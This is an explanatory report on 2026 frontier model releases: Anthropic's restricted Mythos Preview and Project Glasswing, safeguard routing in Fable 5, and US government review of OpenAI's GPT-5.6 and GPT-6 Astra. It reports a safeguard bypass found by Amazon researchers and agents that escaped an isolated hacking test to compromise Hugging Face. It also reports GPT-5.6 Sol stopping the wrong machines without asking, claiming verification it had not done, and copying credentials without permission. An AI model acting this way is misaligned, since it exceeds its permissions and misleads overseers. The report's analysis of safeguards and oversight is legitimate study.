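GPT-4o, whose loss had caused the outcry, got fifteen days' notice, the shortest of the four later retirements. That is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice", although subscribers had known since August that OpenAI was watching usage to decide how long to keep the model. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone. If that percentage covers everyone on ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity among the paying users who could select it.

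Some ChatGPT users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o before OpenAI retired it, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI gave business and university customers longer, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. They could use GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular task.

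Developers get firmer guarantees than ChatGPT subscribers do. OpenAI's *Deprecations* requires at least six months' notice before a generally available API model is retired, and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. Preview models may be retired with about two weeks' notice. Under these rules, OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would remove the original GPT-5 from the API on 11 December. Developers who used `chatgpt-4o-latest`, one of the API's GPT-4o models, had three months' notice before it closed in February 2026, about six times as long as ChatGPT subscribers had.

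Advance notice of a model's retirement doesn't satisfy everyone. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after its launch, and moved existing conversations to newer models. In *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a heavy user who had built workflows around GPT-5.1 objected that replacing a model is not the same as helping people migrate from it. The user asked OpenAI to restore the model or sell continued access to a fixed version. Because new models arrive every few months, a subscriber who needs predictable behaviour may have to retest the same work each time, even with advance notice.

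## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: access for defenders first

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, far more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at programming, research and office work. OpenAI had given GPT-5 to every ChatGPT user eight months earlier, but Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them.

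Anthropic gave defenders access to the model first, on terms set out in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The programme had twelve launch partners, including Anthropic. The others were Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

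### What the model could do

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Mythos Preview could do both, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill with exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release.

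Anthropic measured the difference on version 147 of the Firefox browser. It gave each model a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and asked for an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's sandbox, which normally confines malicious code. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, both since fixed. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those bugs, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In separate work, the model chained four flaws into a browser attack that escaped the sandbox.

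To look for unknown flaws, Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and began with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then checked each report and discarded the trivial ones. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws.

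One of these bugs had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Computers number the data they exchange so that the receiver can report what has arrived, and OpenBSD compared these numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. That works if the numbers are within about two billion (2^31) of each other. But OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range that the other computer claimed to have received, so an attacker could choose a number far enough away to make the subtraction overflow. OpenBSD then treated the number as both below one limit and above another. It deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly.

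Outside tests found limits to the model's hacking abilities. Britain's AISI saw significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, but Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. In another outside assessment, included in the system card, the model could take over a small company network with weak security, but it failed on a simulated industrial control system and couldn't find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The assessors treated these results as a minimum estimate of its abilities because it was still improving when it reached the computing limit.

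Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic did so at its own discretion, so customers could not have predicted the decision from the policy.

### Find, fix, build safeguards, release

Anthropic's plan had four steps:

1. Glasswing partners and Anthropic use Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software.
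2. The people who maintain that software fix them.
3. Anthropic tries out new safeguards on a less dangerous model, the next Claude Opus.
4. Once the safeguards are good enough, Anthropic releases models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone.

The announcement gave no date for the fourth step and no test result that would show the safeguards were ready.

During the preview, Anthropic used classifiers to monitor three kinds of request. The first, such as writing a computer worm, almost never has a harmless purpose. The second, such as developing exploits, has legitimate uses but could do serious damage. The third, searching for flaws, is usually legitimate. Anthropic blocked none of them because it had vetted the users. For a public model, it planned to block the first kind and most of the second.

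The second step was slow from the start. By the day of the announcement, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so Anthropic could describe only a few without helping attackers. For some of the others, it published a hash, a short string computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can use the hash to check that the description hasn't changed.

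Anthropic reported its first results on 22 May in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

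Open-source software did much worse. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws in them. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

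### One model, two products

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* still said that, as far as the company knew, no AI developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later, nine weeks after the April announcement.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day for Glasswing partners and others who already had Mythos Preview. When a user asks Fable 5 for something risky in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. It does the same with some requests that look like distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5.

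Passing a request to a weaker model frustrates customers less than refusing it, because they still get an answer. A programmer building an online shop gets the full model nearly all the time, while someone asking for a Windows exploit gets a model that Anthropic considers unable to write it. But a biologist with a legitimate question may also get the weaker model, at a launch price twice that of Anthropic's Opus models. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer such mistakes over time.

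This probably explains how Anthropic could go from having no adequate safeguards to a public release in a week. On 2 June it said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. With Fable 5 it gave up some precision, since a filter that diverts too many requests is easier to build than one that diverts only dangerous ones. Internal and outside red-teamers had also tested the model before release, so Anthropic must have been working on the launch while telling the public that the safeguards didn't yet exist. Customers and Glasswing partners could reasonably have expected a longer wait.

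According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended both models three days after the launch because of a US export-control directive and later restored them.

Anthropic has since widened access to the less restricted product in steps. In August it let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results, without direct access to the model (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). In October it merged Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals and created three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Existing Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access.

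Version 5.2 keeps this division, with Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* refers readers to a single system card for both. Mythos Preview began as a temporary stage before general release, but trusted access to the Mythos models now looks permanent, much like OpenAI's arrangement for voice cloning.

### Did the head start work?

Nine weeks was too short for the usual process of fixing software flaws. By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw gives the maintainer 90 days before publishing it. A maintainer who received a report on 7 April could therefore have taken until 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 came out, and still met the deadline. Users would then have needed more time to install the fix.

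However, if Fable 5's safeguards held, its release did not end defenders' head start, because attackers still couldn't use the model's full abilities. If open-weight models lagged by the estimated six to seven months, attackers would have been able to download a similar model between early October and early November 2026. Anthropic's figures for 2 November are therefore a reasonable test of what defenders had achieved in time.

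The security company VulnCheck judged the results harshly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since early September, while Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings to its total.

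Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared. But on its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of fixes and explains how it counts them:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
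| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed, on Anthropic's dashboard | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which the maintainer has since released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compared the two sets of figures and found that VulnCheck had copied the numbers correctly but had used the ledger's narrower category. The ledger reveals a flaw's details only after a delay, by convention about 45 days from the fix. That delay can't explain the whole difference, because the dashboard already showed 421 fixes in early September, nearly twice as many as the ledger showed two months later. The dashboard is probably more accurate, and the ledger is a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

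Even the higher figure is only 12% of the reported flaws. Between 22 May and 2 November, fixes rose from 97 to 629, or a little over three a day, while reports rose by about 21 a day. At that rate of fixes, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws already reported. Some reports will turn out to be wrong or not worth fixing, so the real backlog is smaller, but it was growing when the head start was due to end.

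Both counts leave out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes in a single version of Firefox exceed VulnCheck's total for the whole project. The partners' products include some of the most widely used software in the world, so the open-source figures miss what may be most of Glasswing's benefit. Outsiders can't check the size of that benefit, because most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and its partners.

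The counts also don't show how serious the flaws were. In April, professional reviewers hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, by September, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws assessed by both it and the maintainers as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually know better whether an attacker can reach the faulty code.

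VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally be a sign that the head start worked, since its purpose was to get flaws fixed before anyone exploited them. Nobody knows how many attackers would have found the same flaws if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards in April.

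### Why fixing fell behind

Human reviewers could not keep up with the model. By November, outside firms had checked only about 17% of the model's possible findings, and Anthropic was holding confirmed flaws it had lacked the capacity to report. Delay made some of this work useless. In its June review of the ledger, VulnCheck noted several flaws that maintainers had apparently fixed before Anthropic reported them, and an OpenSSL vulnerability that another company, AISLE, had already supplied a fix for.

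Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at their request. By November these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. Direct reports save Anthropic time but can waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could see, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low in severity, and had not yet judged 9.

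That is a much worse record than the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic lists as real. The 94.2% covers only findings that an outside firm has checked, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. A maintainer can't use it to predict how many unchecked reports will be useful. Curl's record may be unusually bad, because programmers had already examined its code very thoroughly.

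AI could help by writing the fixes too, but it may struggle with complicated flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested Opus 4.8 and an OpenAI model on six complicated, high-impact flaws. Both models rarely produced a fix that closed every known route of attack without changing how the program worked. They may do better on simpler bugs. By 22 May, businesses had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, but they were repairing their own code and had staff who knew it.

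### The dispute over "too dangerous to release"

Journalists called Mythos Preview "too dangerous to release", as they had GPT-2, although Anthropic's April announcement doesn't contain the phrase. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), for example, carried a caption describing the model as one that Anthropic had initially deemed too dangerous to release. Many readers therefore saw Fable 5 as a reversal. But Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted everyone to be able to use models of this class safely, and Fable 5 came with safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked. The release conflicted more with the impression Anthropic had given about timing than with its stated plan.

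In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Mythos Preview with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 out of general caution because it didn't know what the model might do. He argued that releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have given anyone with a credit card a large supply of zero-day exploits for nearly all important software. The comparison is fair, because OpenAI had no evidence that people would cause much harm with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic had working exploits.

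Garrity suspected a marketing campaign because the company offered so little evidence at launch. It could hardly have published more about the flaws, since more than 99% were still unfixed, but it could have given outsiders better statistics. Independent tests support the main claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also calls the model a step up, but says performance in the field was already improving rapidly. Rivals were therefore likely to match it soon.

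Several people who work on software and security supported the restriction. The programmer Simon Willison did so in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Carlini and colleagues, who are security researchers but also work for Anthropic, compared models like Mythos Preview to fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they helped defenders more in the long run. The researchers expect these models to help defenders more in the long run too, but think attackers could have the advantage at first if developers release the models carelessly.

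Three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, have also warned that attackers using AI are likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term, CyberScoop reported. Their warning supports giving defenders time but also suggests a few months won't be enough.

### Who was left out

The first partners were large, and they gained the most. A company such as Oracle or Palo Alto Networks owns its code, pays engineers to fix it and can send customers an update. SecurityPal (2026) pointed out that the same model sped up repairs at such firms while open-source projects had fixed only 75 serious flaws. SecurityPal sells security services, but Anthropic's own figures support the observation.

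Choosing large firms first was still sensible, because one fix in Windows or a major browser protects a vast number of people. The way Anthropic divided its support is harder to defend. It offered 25 times as much in credits for using Mythos Preview as in donations to open-source organisations, although maintainers lacked time rather than bug reports. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced another $35 million in credits, partly for fixing flaws in widely used projects. Credits can help a volunteer write a fix faster, but they don't pay for the time needed to check it.

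Small maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme, and they received Mythos Preview's findings even without access to the model. But maintainers who get only reports can't set the pace or direct the model to the code that worries them most. The scanning service that Anthropic opened to open-source projects in October gives maintainers more control because they can request a scan themselves, although they also have to sort through the results.

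All eleven outside launch partners were headquartered in the United States. Anthropic presented the project partly as a matter of national security and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. In June it added 150 organisations, including companies in power, water and healthcare. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly also got access (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

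Countries outside these alliances benefit when Microsoft or an open-source project releases a fix, because the same update reaches users everywhere. But they get no such fixes for software that only they use, such as a national tax system or a local bank's payment program. If their defenders can't get Mythos, they have to wait for a comparable open-weight model, which attackers can download on the same day.

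## GPT-5.6, June and July 2026: a release limited at the government's request

Anthropic made its own decision in April 2026 to keep Mythos Preview from the public. By June the US government was taking part in such decisions. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 26 June, but at the Trump administration's request it gave them to only about 20 organisations. It released them publicly 13 days later, after the Commerce Department agreed.

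| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order for a voluntary review of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them for everyone |
| 26 June | OpenAI starts the limited preview of GPT-5.6, and the government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
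| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on Anthropic, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 8 July | News outlets report that the Commerce Department has cleared GPT-5.6 |
| 9 July | OpenAI begins the public release |
| 4 August | Officials show the finished review framework to selected companies |

### The order of 2 June

Trump had declined to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government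 access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get the model next. Under the order, none of this authorises the government to require a licence to release a model.

The order's text puts the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, although news reports described them as a wait before public release. A developer that followed the steps in sequence could spend 30 days with the government and then run a partner preview, for which the order sets no length. If that preview took 13 days, as OpenAI's did, customers would wait 43 days.

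The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had struggled in both areas, since maintainers couldn't keep up with the reports of flaws and its first partners were large firms. A government is well placed to help with both, whatever one thinks of its role in approving releases.

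### Anthropic withdraws two models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Its export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed a way to check nationality.

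The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used a particular way of prompting to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

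Anthropic tried the same exploit demonstration on eight other models. All of them succeeded, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, also reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that he found no risks that other public models didn't already pose.

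Officials may have feared that one bypass would lead to others. That would have been a good reason to demand a fix and more testing, but the public evidence doesn't justify taking the model away from everyone. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases, because every model's safeguards have some narrow weakness.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary programming by mistake. It also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for federal research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

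Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's researchers thought highly of the old safeguards, even though the weakness of those safeguards had apparently prompted the order.

### Who decided on GPT-5.6

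ABC News reported that Lutnick and Altman discussed the release of GPT-5.6 on 24 June. According to Techopedia, Lutnick warned Altman not to release it publicly without prior approval. An internal OpenAI memo, first reported by The Information, described "approving access customer by customer".

OpenAI used milder wording in public, writing in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it only sent a list. But OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan, for *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), that it proposed names, that the government gave feedback, and that the initial users had government approval. Officials could therefore keep out a customer that OpenAI had proposed.

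The agencies hadn't finished designing the procedure in the June order, so these officials were not following it. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department only advises. But Altman named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the officials involved in the approval, according to Quartz. The Commerce Department then approved the public release.

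OpenAI's own rules would have allowed a public launch. The company rated GPT-5.6 High, but not Critical, in cybersecurity and biology, and judged the safeguards sufficient. Sol, the largest of the three models, had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but had not put together a complete working attack by itself.

OpenAI also gave a safety reason for releasing the model in phases, since test thresholds can't capture every way people might use it or combine it with other tools. That reason is fair, but it doesn't explain the limited preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Altman announced the preview as "Bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The government's request must have led OpenAI to change that plan.

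### How voluntary was it?

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. It had received a request about a model it hadn't launched, whereas Anthropic had received a binding order about Fable 5, which was already on sale. Fable 5's users lost a tool they were using, but OpenAI's customers could carry on with GPT-5.5. The government was concerned about GPT-5.6's abilities in general, rather than a specific weakness like the one Anthropic had to repair.

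The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. This is persuasive, because when Lutnick spoke to Altman, his department had kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 12 days, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, as Anthropic had delayed Mythos Preview without any such pressure.

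OpenAI said that complying was the fastest route to a broad launch "in the coming weeks", while it worked with officials on a process that later releases could follow. It objected to making government approval of customers the "long-term default", saying that this keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It also claimed that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. If so, its objection is stronger, because each week of delay withholds a tool that is probably more useful to defenders than to attackers.

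The government also had serious reasons for concern. According to Roytburg and Nolan, it wanted to keep advanced hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. An attacker who got past the safeguards might have had similar help at a lower cost. Anyone who thought Anthropic was right to hold back Mythos Preview in April had reason to want GPT-5.6 checked in June.

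Critics mostly objected to how officials had limited the release. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was using existing legal powers to create "a backdoor licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that the supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory approval. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for an "almost vibes-based system".

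Several critics nevertheless accept that a government sometimes needs to stop a release. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power with disclosure and court review. On the day it had to withdraw its models, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in law.

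Without such rules, outsiders can't easily tell a security decision from a favour. Altman confirmed at the launch that OpenAI was still talking with the administration about a possible government equity position. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a national security risk. Nobody has shown that the talks or the dispute affected the decisions.

### What the 13 days produced

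According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, CAISI ran additional tests before the Commerce Department gave its approval, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of human red-teaming and wanted to learn from its partners whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

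The published results show little about what the limited release achieved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks on the safeguards, equivalent to one Nvidia A100 chip running for about 80 years. But the preview version of the card gave the same figure in June, so the number can't measure what the preview added.

The July card describes some worrying faults. In one case an OpenAI employee told Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, and stopped the work running on them. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be lost. In another case it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. To keep a job running, it also copied login credentials to another machine without permission.

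OpenAI says this behaviour is rare but more frequent than with GPT-5.5, and advises people to supervise the model on long programming tasks. The cases show that clearance did not require OpenAI to fix every known fault. OpenAI found them by monitoring its own staff's use, so they aren't evidence of what the outside partners or CAISI found.

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of Sol and a variant without the usual refusals. The strongest set-up scored 68.3% on World-Class Bio, an expert biology test, compared with 59.7% for GPT-5.5. The score rose less, from 82% to 85%, on a task that required reproducing biological AI models from scientific papers. OpenAI kept its High rating in biology because the models passed three of its four indicative thresholds for High and none of the three for Critical.

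OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards at launch blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. People using ChatGPT and Codex could retry a blocked request on a weaker model. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would still hinder legitimate users and promised to reduce this problem after the release. The preview may have reduced false alarms, but it did not eliminate them.

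CAISI's findings remained inside the government. Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, reported on 10 June that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a bypass helps attackers. But Britain's AISI had published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, and CAISI could likewise have disclosed how many serious weaknesses it found and whether OpenAI had fixed them. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether the testing needed 13 days or whether it changed the model.

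The delay was also far too short to give defenders a useful head start, given how slowly maintainers had worked through Glasswing's reports. Its benefit must have come mainly from testing, which the government kept secret.

### The review process after GPT-5.6

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. A White House official told Axios that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Companies that weren't invited didn't learn what the framework contained.

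Most of what outsiders know comes from sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model must be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix a serious fault before the planned launch.

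Open-weight models are exempt, which is backwards on safety grounds because their release can't be undone. The exemption does have practical reasons, since open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones and many come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to seek the US government's "good graces", in the words of a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But American companies release open-weight models too, and OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss in 2025 showed that a developer can test one thoroughly before publishing it.

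The secrecy has drawn criticism from both left and right. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public wouldn't learn the criteria, the companies covered or the trusted partners. The Center for American Progress warned that an administration could secretly give its own party, but not the opposition, early access to a powerful model before an election. This scenario is hypothetical, but nothing in the framework's known terms would expose it.

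On 13 October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes that officials keep the detailed hacking tests classified but publish a simple measure of computing power or capability. Developers could then tell whether to expect a review and allow time for it before announcing a launch date.

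## GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: paying subscribers made to wait

OpenAI submitted its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, for the government's unpublished review before launching it on 3 September 2026. It had already delayed the model by several weeks for safety work, and customers complained little about the delay. They got angry after the launch, when corporate security customers could use Astra but people paying up to $200 a month for ChatGPT could not. OpenAI opened the model to those subscribers the next day.

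| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models under test break into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI then pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
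| 3 September | OpenAI launches Astra for customers in Daybreak, its security programme, and Altman apologises to everyone else within hours |
| 4 September | OpenAI opens Astra to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans |
| By 7 September | Developers can use Astra through the API |
| 7 October | OpenAI starts giving Plus subscribers a different model, GPT-6 Sol, in ordinary chat |

### Why the launch slipped by weeks

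The July incident began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's agents were supposed to attack practice targets on isolated machines, but they escaped and compromised Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week later. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, as did an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra did not take part, but the two-week training pause, the first of two in 2026, interrupted some of its training too.

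After Astra's own test results came in, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, writing that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. It stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

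Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might have been inflated, because the flaws it was tested on may have been in its training data. By 1 September OpenAI had built a similar test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than Sol on this test, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it also found a way to run commands on a computer whose browser had only opened a web file.

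OpenAI has not said when it originally meant to launch Astra, so the length of the delay is unknown. A spokesperson told Forlini only that it was "a certain number of weeks", and that everything had stopped after the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI had then taken extra time over safety. *OpenAI Is Now Rationing Capability by Tier* (Owen, 2026) reports that Altman gave Bloomberg Television the same explanation. The September release probably did not depend on the training run that resumed on 28 August, which was for later versions of the model.

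Government review may have taken up some of the 27 days between the August notice and the launch. The review can last up to 30 days, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed when it handed the model over. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters Astra had gone through a "standard testing process" and declined to describe it.

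### What the weeks bought

OpenAI's headline result was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

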